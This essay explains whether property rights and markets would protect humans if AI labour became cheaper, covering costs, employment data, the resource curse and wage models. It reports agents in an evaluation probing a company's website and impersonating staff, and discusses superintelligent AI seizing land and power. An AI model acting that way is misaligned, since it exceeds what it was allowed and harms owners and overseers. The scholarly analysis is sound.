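# Whether property rights and capitalism can protect humans once AI labour is cheaper than human labour

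## What cheaper AI labour means and what a property right is

Economists, political philosophers and AI safety researchers have studied whether human property would be secure if AI labour came to cost less than human labour in most or all occupations. AI labour here means work done by AI systems, including the robots they direct, that people could otherwise do for pay. Most adults today live on wages, either their own or a family member's, or on pensions and benefits that governments fund in large part from taxes on wages. If people could no longer live on wages, they would have to live on what they own or on what others give them. Some writers expect this to go tolerably well, since ownership does not depend on being useful. Retired people, for example, keep their houses and shares after they stop working. Others hold that employers and governments treated ordinary people well mainly because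 they needed people's work, and that ownership is a weak protection without that need.

A fifty-year-old translator, for example, might own the flat she lives in and $500,000 in shares. AI systems translate as well as she does for less than she needs to live on, and she couldn't earn a living from her other skills either. Her shares yield 4%, or $20,000 a year. The dispute is about what will keep the flat and shares hers once nobody needs her work, and whether they will be enough to live on.

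### Property and possession

The translator's shares are capital, meaning produced or purchased assets that yield income, such as factories, data centres and company shares. Her flat is partly capital and partly land. Economists classify land separately because people can produce very little more of it, so rising demand raises its price but hardly changes its quantity. Once she lives on income from her property and does no paid work, she is a rentier. The word is often used with some contempt, but here it only describes where her income comes from.

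A property right is a claim that other people recognise and someone enforces. It entitles the owner to use a thing, earn from it, exclude others from it and transfer it. Lawyers often call it a bundle because different people can hold different parts. If a woman lets a flat she owns, the tenant gets the use of it while she keeps the rent and the power to sell. A bank with a mortgage on the flat can force a sale if she stops paying, and the city may forbid her to run a hotel there. She can therefore lose much of what the flat was worth to her and still legally own it, for example if a new tax takes nearly all the rent.

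Possession is only physical control. If a squatter moves into a flat while its owner is abroad, he possesses it, but she still has the right to it. The difference is in how other people act: the police remove him, the land registry keeps her name on the title, and a bank will lend against the flat to her but not to him. If nobody would do any of these things, her right would have no practical effect.

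Her shares depend on other people even more than the flat does, because she could bolt the flat's door but cannot physically hold part of a company. Her ownership consists of an entry in a register and the willingness of directors to pay her the dividend, brokers to carry out a sale, and courts to compel them if they refuse. Humans do most of that work today, and governments pay for the courts and the police out of taxes.

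### What "cheaper" means

The price of AI work usually appears as a price per token, a token being a fragment of text a few letters long that a language model reads or writes. An employer who is deciding whom to hire needs a different figure, the cost of a finished task of equal quality. Suppose that an AI system makes an attempt, a person checks it, and the system tries again whenever the check fails. On average, then,

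cost per finished task = (p × n + k) / s + e

where p is the price per token, n the number of tokens in one attempt, k the cost of checking one attempt, s the share of attempts that pass, and e the expected loss from errors that the checker misses.

In a hypothetical example, a person would do a job for $200, including the cost of her own mistakes. An AI attempt uses $2 worth of tokens and takes $30 of somebody's time to check. Half the attempts pass, and missed errors cost an average of $20 per finished job. The finished job then costs $84, so AI labour is much cheaper. If the price per token fell by 90%, the cost would drop only to $80.40, because nearly all of it comes from checking and errors. If the job were harder and only one attempt in eight passed, the cost at the original token price would be $276, and the person would keep the work however cheap tokens became.

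The number of tokens used per attempt also changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that harder tasks often need more steps and that models complete them with longer outputs. If the price per token halves but the model uses three times as many tokens, each attempt costs 50% more.

### Prices, jobs and adoption in late 2026

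*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates what each model cost to run on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, by multiplying the number of tokens the model used by the lowest price per token available at the time. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the benchmarks cover difficult science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering. Among the models that offered the best performance for the money, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Across all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. Over the same period, the cost of running the strongest models of the day rose three- to eighteenfold a year because these models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

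These two trends are compatible because new AI abilities tend to be expensive at first but get cheap quickly. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on a set of abstract puzzles, according to a figure cited by Gundlach and colleagues.

List prices show a slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 posted prices to a scale of model capability and estimated that, at equal capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). It did not fall at all from January to July 2026. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, since some estimates show a rise and others a fall. The first version of the paper reported a per-task result, which Zhu withdrew in the November 2026 revision. The main weakness of the per-task estimates is that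 their token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year, much faster than Zhu's index shows. Much of the gap arises because Epoch tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, across models and settings, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Zhu's data cannot refute Epoch's estimate, because the per-task series covers only 14 of the 87 models on which Epoch's cheapest routes rely. A buyer who switches at once to the cheapest adequate model has probably saved a great deal, but it is uncertain how much an ordinary customer has saved. None of these figures includes the time spent checking the AI's work or the cost of missed errors.

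Employers are not generally shedding workers, as they would be if AI labour were already cheaper across the board. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month through June 2026, using records from the payroll company ADP. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, leaving the exposed group 19% below where it would be had it kept pace. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employers in the exposed occupations cut young workers' employment mostly by hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing them, and base pay has so far changed little.

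Researchers dispute how much of this AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed when the reported gap was 16%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive, not as proof of cause: some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Other evidence supports a role for AI. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, and the declines cluster in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Interest rates and remote work don't easily explain that pattern. It seems reasonable to treat AI as one likely cause, though nobody has yet measured its share.

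Similarly, *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, a survey by the trade publication PYMNTS, found that firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. It also found that 14% of the firms now earn money by repairing what AI systems produce, which gives some indication of the checking costs in the formula above.

Use of AI is spreading, though most American firms still report none. The share of businesses that had used AI in any function during the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, according to Census Bureau data that the consultancy Kent Applied charts in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the same survey that the figure is about 41% among firms with at least 250 employees.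 Willison also warns against comparing these numbers with older ones, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". Large firms are more likely to use AI and employ more people, so a count of firms understates the share of workers whose employers use it. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* put use at 18% of firms around the end of 2025, and at 32% when it weighted firms by employment. All of these figures measure only whether a firm uses AI, so one that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that has closed its call centre.

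### Work that is not yet cheaper to automate

The price falls described above are all for text and code, not physical work. An hour of a robot's work also means paying for the machine, its upkeep, its electricity and a person to free it when it gets stuck, and cheaper tokens reduce only the cost of deciding what the robot should do. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, presents national survey data in which agriculture, transportation and construction lag well behind information, finance and professional services in adopting AI. None of these figures is evidence that a machine can yet undercut a roofer or a home carer.

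Much office work has not passed the test either. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of general capability. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but the result carries some weight because these models do so well on tests. A month earlier Epoch had also concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research and development. The quality of AI labour is a more likely obstacle than its quantity, since Epoch estimates that the computing capacity now under construction could run more AI agents than the United States has workers.

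Work that depends on experience is also holding up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has grown faster for experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot easily write down. The declines among young workers are in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge. Some customers also want to deal with a person, and 23% of the small businesses that PYMNTS surveyed had gained customers for that reason.

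So only a minority of workers are in the translator's position for now. AI labour is plausibly cheaper for text and code tasks that someone can specify in advance and check quickly. The argument about property concerns what happens if it becomes cheaper for nearly all tasks.

### Three different threats

People who worry about the translator often have different dangers in mind, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

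Other humans may use AI against her. The people who own or command the AI systems could be company directors, a ruling party or a handful of very rich families, and once they no longer need her as a worker, a taxpayer or a soldier, they may stop caring what she thinks of them. They might seize her shares, which would be expropriation, the taking of property from its owner without consent or adequate payment. They might also use lawful dispossession, taking her property through legal steps such as a new statute, a tax, a contract she had little choice but to sign, or a judgment in a lawsuit she could not afford to fight. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers, or people in general, want it to pursue. Better alignment would not necessarily help her, because the AI systems may already be doing exactly what their makers want.

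In another scenario, AI systems themselves take people's property. This worry mostly concerns superintelligent agents, AI systems that pursue their own goals and far exceed the best humans at nearly every task. If such agents took over land, power stations and companies, the billionaire would lose his property along with the translator, and a fairer division of wealth among humans would protect neither of them. No such agent exists today, but AI systems have overstepped their bounds in small ways. Epoch AI reported three events in October 2026 in which agents in an outside company's evaluation probed its website and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data, and the episode is weak evidence about what much stronger agents would do, but it shows that an AI system can intrude on somebody's property without the owner's permission.

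Finally, she may keep everything she owns and still be unable to live on it. Her subsistence cost is the price of the food, shelter and energy she needs to stay alive. Suppose this comes to $15,000 a year, including upkeep and taxes on the flat, and her dividends more than cover it. Then firms that run data centres and robot factories bid for the same electricity and land, and her costs double to $30,000. Police and courts can't help her, because nobody has robbed her and her title is still valid. She sells $10,000 worth of shares in the first year to cover the gap, collects smaller dividends in the second, and at constant prices has nothing left after about 28 years. The flat may have become very valuable, but she can only use that value by selling it, and then she has to pay for somewhere else to live at the new prices. Her dividends might also rise if the companies she part-owns profit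 from AI, so the outcome depends largely on whether they rise faster than her costs.

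## The argument that markets and states treated people well because they needed them

The pessimistic argument is that employers and governments will treat the translator well only while they need her. It starts from the facts that she paid for her flat and shares by working, and that taxes from people like her have largely funded the state that protects her ownership of them.

A short version of the argument comes from an online discussion of *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an essay about human extinction. The essay argues that AI systems far more capable than people would probably end up with goals nobody intended. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so such systems would compete with humans for both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from AI, put the essay on its website in February 2025, and it appeared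 on the forum LessWrong on 5 August.

One commenter objected that there would be many competing AI firms, that all of them would want secure property, and that human owners would benefit from the same rules. Another replied that capitalism had been good for humans only because capitalists could not replace them with something faster, better and cheaper. The pseudonymous writer Noosphere89 makes much the same case elsewhere on the forum. Written out in steps, the reply runs:

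1. Markets pay people for supplying what others want and cannot get more cheaply elsewhere.
2. Most people gained from markets mainly through their labour, which nobody could replace with anything cheaper, faster and better.
3. AI labour will replace human labour in nearly all work.
4. The land and capital that people own will stay desirable to AI systems or to whoever directs them.
5. People whom nobody needs, and who cannot resist, lose what they hold.
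6. People will therefore lose their land and capital.

The commenter made an exception for AI systems that care about people, which would require successful alignment, and thought property rights were a useful protection until then.

Premises 1 to 3 establish only that people lose their wages, and plenty of people already live comfortably without wages. The translator loses her flat only if somebody wants it and takes it. Somebody will plausibly want the flat, or at least the land under it, for a data centre or a robot factory, but premise 5 is much harder to establish. The commenter supported it by pointing to how people treat animals, whose land they take and whose work they rarely want. The premise contains two conditions, being unneeded and being unable to resist, and some of the evidence below suggests that the ability to resist matters more.

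### Why employers and governments needed people

According to this argument, employers bid for workers because they need their labour, and states grant rights to people whose taxes, military service and skills they need. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and power, that such self-interest explains most of what powerful organisations do for ordinary people.

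Competition for workers pushes employers to treat them well, even if the employers are entirely selfish. Suppose a bookkeeper would bring a firm an extra $90,000 a year. If the firm offers her $50,000, a rival can offer $60,000 and still make a profit, and further bidding pushes her pay closer to $90,000. Drago and Laine give the example of Silicon Valley, where firms desperate for programmers offered them stock options, free meals and a laundry service. But if an AI system could do the bookkeeper's work equally well for $15,000, no employer would have a reason to offer her much more than that.

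Wages also give people influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and most have money because they do work that somebody wants. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, companies would have less reason to produce things for ordinary people.

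People who were needed have not always been treated well. Planters in the American South needed enslaved workers, yet those workers received neither wages nor rights, because they could not leave and work for somebody else. Most English households depended on wives' work, but under coverture, the old common-law rule on marriage, the husband controlled most of his wife's property. So being needed protects people through markets only if they are free to refuse an offer and take a better one, and this freedom comes from law and politics.

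The political channel also protects the translator's flat, because competition among employers doesn't prevent theft. A government that taxes incomes gains when its citizens earn more, which gives it a reason to build schools and roads. Drago and Laine count courts that protect property among these investments. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments began investing in education and the rule of law. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

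The military part of this history is contested. In a discussion of the online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one reader suggested that ancient Athens became democratic partly because its warships needed skilled rowers, most of whom came from the middle and lower classes. Another reader rejected the analysis. Some cases clearly don't fit. Russia, for example, conscripted serfs from the early eighteenth century but did not abolish serfdom until 1861. Soldiers may gain some bargaining power when a state needs them, but they must also be able to act together.

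### Oil states as a test of the political channel

Rentier states offer a partial test of this argument because their governments can collect a large income from oil or minerals without taxing anyone's work. If governments respect people's rights mainly because they need tax revenue, people in rentier states should have fewer rights than people in otherwise similar countries. The resource curse is the claim that resource wealth tends to harm the countries that have it, and its political version concerns democracy, corruption and conflict.

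Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, started the statistical debate, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. States that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies tended to be less democratic, and the pattern extended beyond the Middle East. Ross found at least tentative support for several explanations. Oil governments may keep people quiet with low taxes and generous spending, or they may spend the money on repression. Oil may also bring in income without the changes in education and work that created pressure for democracy elsewhere. The first explanation only partly supports the pessimists, because people still benefit from the low taxes and spending.

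A correlation between countries can also mislead. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of oil a year, equal to 20% of its $50 billion economy. A civil war then halves the economy while oil exports stay the same. The ratio rises to 40%, and the war may well have brought a general to power too. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte looked for this problem and concluded that conflict and poor institutions lead to dependence on resources, according to *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a summary by New York University's Development Research Institute of the sceptical research. When they measured countries' resource wealth instead of their dependence on resources, they found that greater resource wealth went with faster growth and better institutions.

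Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. For example, they compared Venezuela after it became an oil exporter with Venezuela before, rather than with Denmark. Their method, country fixed effects, removes all differences between countries that stay constant over time, such as geography. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and that in many versions of the analysis they became more democratic. Romain Wacziarg, whose work NYU DRI also discusses, tested the related claim that autocrats in oil states crack down harder when the oil price rises, and found no good evidence for it.

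Andersen and Ross replied that such a long period mixes two situations. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so the governments of oil-producing countries had less of the money that is supposed to free them from depending on their citizens. Many then nationalised the industry. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change at that point, they found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely in the later period. The nationalisations are also relevant to premise 5, because large companies with excellent lawyers lost control of their oilfields, with or without compensation, once governments believed they could manage without the companies.

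Many dictatorships publish few statistics, so a study that drops every incomplete record loses some of the countries that matter most. When researchers fill these gaps with statistical estimates, the central result of Ross's 2001 study weakens, but they still find a resource curse that begins with the nationalisations of the 1970s.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) surveys hundreds of studies published since 2001. An earlier review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption. It also linked oil to violent conflict in some poor and middle-income countries. Ross is a party to the dispute, so these reviews are not neutral. Still, the claim that oil helps existing dictatorships survive has held up better than the claim that oil makes countries less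 democratic in general.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

It matters a great deal to the translator whether oil only preserves dictatorships or also destroys democracies. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Norway is the best-known example. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and by 2025 its national investment fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden warns against assuming that other countries can copy this. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a competent bureaucracy, little corruption and a critical press.

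Holden's warning matters most for poor autocracies that discover oil. The United States, one of the countries that now lead in AI, already has elections, courts and a large tax administration, so in this respect Norway is a better guide to its future than a dictatorship would be. Drago and Laine are less hopeful, noting that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row. Norway is also an imperfect guide because its state has never stopped needing its people. About 70% of its revenue still comes from sources other than oil, many of which depend on people's work, and Norwegians still staff its army, police and ministries.

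Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals and where about 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected on LessWrong that the two countries differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove that institutions made the difference. It's also unclear how untapped minerals could free a government from relying on taxpayers, though Congo's government does get about a third of its revenue from mining.

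The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, make a closer comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each from that decade on. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept the oil money.

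Neither ruler needed his people's taxes. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in oil autocracies such as Oman to credible threats of revolt that made it safer for rulers to share the oil money than to keep it. If they are right, people can do reasonably well under a government that does not need their work, as long as they can still threaten it. Drago and Laine reply that such bargains are unstable and that AI would weaken the threat, since a government with cheap surveillance and autonomous drones could find and defeat rebels early.

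These studies measure democracy, corruption, conflict and child deaths, but not whether citizens kept their houses and savings. Property can be secure even where political competition is limited. Singapore, for example, has had the same ruling party since 1959 and protects private property well. The research on oil therefore supports the political channel only in part. Governments that do not need taxes seem to find it easier to withhold political rights, but it does not follow that they take people's property.

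### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is the resource curse with AI in place of oil. Companies would earn their money from AI systems and the state would tax the companies, so neither would gain much by educating people or keeping them healthy. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied on average only 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether government revenue comes to look more like Norway's or more like Saudi Arabia's, about 75% of which comes from oil. In their example, parents may still prefer a human teacher, but a government that no longer expected to tax the pupils' future wages would have one less reason to pay for the school.

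They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to invest in other industries and the people who work in them. An oil state also needs humans to guard the wells, collect customs duties and keep the ruler in office. AI and robots could eventually do all of that, and their supply would grow rather than run out.

The prediction is least convincing for democracies. A democratic government funds schools partly because voters want them, and voters would still want them if educating people no longer raised tax revenue. Drago and Laine accept that strong democratic institutions can break a resource curse, and think democracy is a likely precondition for breaking this one. But they expect competition between countries to make breaking it difficult, because a state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind states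 that did not.

Companies could still have customers if most people had no money, because the owners of AI could trade with one another. Noosphere89 quotes a scenario from another LessWrong user, dr_s, in which about 10,000 people own all the AI systems and robots, exchange the output with each other and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Drago and Laine suggest that such owners might spend their wealth on colonising Mars or on securing their own position. In either case, the translator's shares would protect her only if they were in the companies that owned the AI and those companies still paid her.

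Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which nobody has to decide to neglect people. A firm replaces staff with AI because its rivals have done so and it would otherwise lose customers. It then spends part of its profits lobbying against rules that would slow it down. The government adopts AI in its army and administration because other countries are doing the same. Each decision makes sense to the person who makes it, but together these decisions leave people with less influence over the economy and the state. Owners and officials may lose control too if they come to rely on AI systems they cannot understand.

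Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may grow richer through investments or government payments while the human share of wealth falls and AI systems make more of the decisions. In the absolute case, people can no longer get necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or companies stop producing what they need. The translator could live well under relative disempowerment, but she would have less and less power to stop it from becoming absolute.

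In their view, government payments do not fully solve the problem. A state that supports its citizens with taxes on AI gains power over them because it can cut the payments, and the citizens lose the leverage they had as taxpayers. This seems right but incomplete, since many retired people already depend on government payments and have not become powerless.

Critics also question whether AI progress would continue uninterrupted, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies as a premise that such accounts share. Mass unemployment could lead voters to restrict AI while their votes still counted, though it is unclear whether they would manage this before companies and governments came to depend on AI. The LessWrong reader who objected to the comparison of Norway and Congo made a different complaint, that the scenario in *The Intelligence Curse* seems to need AI progress to stop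 after AI can do every job but before it becomes dangerous in itself. If progress continued, people might have more to fear from the AI systems than from the systems' owners.

### Pensioners, disabled people and heirs

Many people who do no paid work are secure in their property today, which is the most serious difficulty for premise 5. In the discussion under *The Problem*, the commenter who trusted property rights asked why the system does not dispossess pensioners, disabled people or the rich who live on their investments. A person whose disability has always kept her from working can inherit a house, and the police will remove a burglar from it. A twenty-five-year-old with a trust fund can collect its income without ever working. None of these people could hold off the police or the army, and many own things that others want.

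The protection does not depend on how useful the owner is. A court settles a dispute about a house by looking at the deed, not the owner's job, and millions of officials, bankers and neighbours routinely follow the same rules. Anyone who wanted to dispossess the unproductive would have to change the law, decide who counted as unproductive and get all those people to comply. Premise 5 is therefore false as a general statement about people in modern societies, and its defenders have to explain why humans as a whole would be worse off than pensioners are.

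The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel builds on this objection. He suggests that AI systems might come to support humans as working taxpayers support the old. By his estimate, an American with a six-figure income pays roughly 20% of it to old people. Few would voluntarily give that much to a seventy-year-old stranger, let alone to a millionaire retiree in Illinois. They pay because otherwise they would have to break the law or leave a country where they are doing well. Patel adds that they might well leave if the tax rate were 99%, and he uses this point to develop a proposal for how to treat AI systems, which belongs with the other proposals.

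In one respect, the comparison overstates what supporting humans might cost. If AI multiplied total output by fifty, humans could consume as much as the whole economy produces today and use only 2% of the new total. That is much less than the 20% that Patel's taxpayer bears, although the share might rise if food and housing had to compete with data centres for land and electricity.

### Would the same protections work with AI agents?

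Defenders of the pessimistic argument reply that pensioners have protections that are easy to overlook because they are so ordinary.

Workers expect to grow old, so a thirty-year-old who voted to confiscate pensioners' houses would expect the rule to apply to her one day. AI agents do not age, but newer systems may displace them, and an agent that expected this might favour rules to protect displaced agents. The translator would benefit only if the agent owned something it wanted to keep after its displacement and the rules also covered humans. Agents that never expected to become obsolete might still have a different reason to protect human property, which is the fear that they would be the next to lose theirs.

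Families also protect people who cannot work. Most disabled people and pensioners have relatives who work, vote or hold office, and who would be furious if the state took a parent's home. The Nazi murder of disabled and mentally ill people shows both the strength and the limits of this protection. The government, which described these people as a burden, began killing them in 1939 and had murdered about 70,000 in gas chambers by August 1941. Hitler then halted that part of the programme after protests from relatives and churches, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until 1945.

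An AI agent has no human parents or children. It might still care about people if its makers had trained it to, but people would then be relying on successful alignment, which the pessimists already treat as an exception. If the danger comes from other humans, affection would probably protect the families and friends of those who control AI, and perhaps their compatriots, but the translator may belong to none of these groups.

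Pensioners also vote, in large numbers in most rich countries. Voting could protect people for quite some time, because AI systems have no vote and human voters could defend their property even if none of them worked. But elections have force only because soldiers, judges and officials carry out the results. If AI systems came to do those jobs, the vote would matter only as long as those systems, or the people commanding them, obeyed it. Giving AI systems the vote would be riskier still. One LessWrong commenter imagines a world of 8 billion humans who do no useful work and 8 trillion AIs that do all of it, where the AIs might vote for taxes on land and other property so high that no human could pay them.

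Patel's own explanation, that paying is easier than refusing, carries over to AI best because it doesn't depend on affection or old age. At first, AI companies would need factories, power contracts and courts that humans own or run, so breaking the law would hurt them badly. It would hurt them less as AI systems learned to build and run these things themselves. A human doctor who moves abroad to escape taxes has to leave patients and friends behind and often needs a new licence, whereas an AI company could perhaps move to a data centre in another country and keep its customers. Patel's explanation would therefore be weakest once AI no longer depended on humans, which is the situation the pessimists fear most.

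A critic of Patel's comparison replied that groups that lose economic power rarely keep political power, and gave the European aristocracy as an example. Aristocrats have had more mixed success in keeping their property. Russian nobles lost their estates after the revolution of 1917. British aristocrats lost most of their political power more gradually, but some remain very rich. The Grosvenor family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in central London. The courts that protect the family's title to that land also protect millions of ordinary homeowners, who would be alarmed if Parliament abolished it. The translator could hope for the same treatment if AI agents held their own property under the same law as she did and could not easily change that law to leave her out.

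## What people could still earn by working

The translator has to worry about her flat and shares because she can no longer live on a wage. Some economists doubt that most people would end up in her position, even if AI systems did every task better than humans. Their argument relies on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in the early nineteenth century to explain why countries trade.

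### Comparative advantage and the wage

A person has a comparative advantage in making a good if she gives up less of other goods to make it than her trading partner does. This can be true even if the partner is better at making everything.

Suppose an hour of machine time costs $1 and yields either 100 reports or 100 repairs. The translator has retrained and can produce 1 report or 10 repairs an hour. The machine is faster at both. She still has a comparative advantage in repairs, because each repair she makes takes the time she would need for a tenth of a report, while each repair the machine makes takes the time it would need for a whole one.

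If she spends an hour on repairs instead of reports, she writes 1 fewer report and makes 10 more repairs. The machine can then make 10 fewer repairs and use that time to write 10 more reports. The total number of repairs stays the same and there are 9 extra reports, which she and the machine's owner can divide so that both gain. This works for any two producers who face different trade-offs, however bad one of them is at everything.

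Customers can get ten repairs from a machine for $0.10, so they will pay her at most $0.10 for the ten she does in an hour, or $0.80 for an eight-hour day. If she wrote reports instead, she would earn a cent an hour. Specialising in repairs multiplies her pay by ten, but she may still not earn enough to feed herself.

Whether a worker who earns $0.80 a day can live on her wage depends on what her food costs. Suppose one plot of land feeds her. If a data centre would rent the plot for $2 a day, no farmer will grow her food on it for less, and she cannot live on her wage. If the plot would rent for only $0.05 a day and machines farm it cheaply, she has most of her wage left after buying food. She then lives well, because other things are also cheap, with a repair costing a cent. Her skill and pay are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how scarce land is in the AI economy. The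 same is true of energy.

*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage does not determine wages, the number of jobs or how the gains are divided. The principle also compares trading only with not trading, so people could gain from trade and still be worse off than before the machines arrived. Ricardo himself wrote that machinery might injure the labouring class, and the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok quotes the passage at the start of a more hopeful essay, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025). In a discussion of that essay, one reader reported the objection that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work but not that they will have enough to eat. Another reader thought Tabarrok had conceded this.

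The wage in the example follows a simple rule:

hourly wage = machine time that an hour of her work saves × price of machine time

She saves a tenth of a machine-hour, so when machine time costs $1 an hour, she earns 10 cents. If it cost $300 an hour, she could earn $30. Much of the dispute among economists is about how the prices of machine time and food would change as people built more machines.

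### Models of wages under full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all tasks humans can. They split work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Machines take over the simple tasks first and move steadily up the ranking. Machines and people are interchangeable in any task that machines have reached. The economy needs every kind of task, so an abundance of one makes the others more valuable.

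Automation then pushes wages in two directions. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also crowds workers into fewer of those tasks, which lowers their pay. Early on, the first effect is stronger, but later the second one wins. Labour stops being scarce altogether once

share of tasks that machines can do = K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units that do equal work in an automated task. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens at 10/11, or about 91%. In one illustration with those quantities, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then start falling steeply at about 83% and lose some 85% of their value. So wages can collapse while there are still tasks that only humans can do. More capital moves the threshold up, which is why Korinek and Suh describe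 a race between automation and investment. They simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | How machines take over tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Keep rising, with output growing by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
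| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start recovering around year 9 |

In this collapse, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds but not to zero. Korinek and Suh's parameters imply that it starts at about 1.4 units of output and ends at 0.5. The exact figure means little, since it depends on their assumption that a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour in an automated task. Nobody in the model goes hungry, because a single representative household owns all the capital and does all the work, and total output grows by 18% a year after the collapse in the baseline scenario. The translator would share in that growth only to the extent that she owned capital.

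Land and minerals make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can produce more of, and give it 10% of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. Scarce resources slow investment, so automation eventually outpaces it, however long the tail of tasks that still need humans.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts scarce resources at the centre of the argument. Matthew Barnett assumes that AI systems can replace people in every task, so that running more of them amounts to adding workers. His production function is

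Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

where Y is output, A technology, L human and AI labour together, K capital and W land. If land were unimportant, doubling workers and capital together would double output and leave wages where they were, much as a second Earth with its own workers and factories would not lower pay on this one. But land does not double. Each worker, human or AI, then has less of it to work with, and wages fall unless technology improves fast enough to compensate.

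If land's share of income is 10%, as in the simulation by Korinek and Suh, and technology stays constant, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital halves the wage. That is painful but hardly a catastrophe for a well-paid worker. However, the rent on a hectare rises about 500-fold over the same period, so a worker's wage can rent only a thousandth as much land as before. People who need land to grow their food are therefore in much more danger than the fall in the wage itself suggests, unless farming comes to need far less land.

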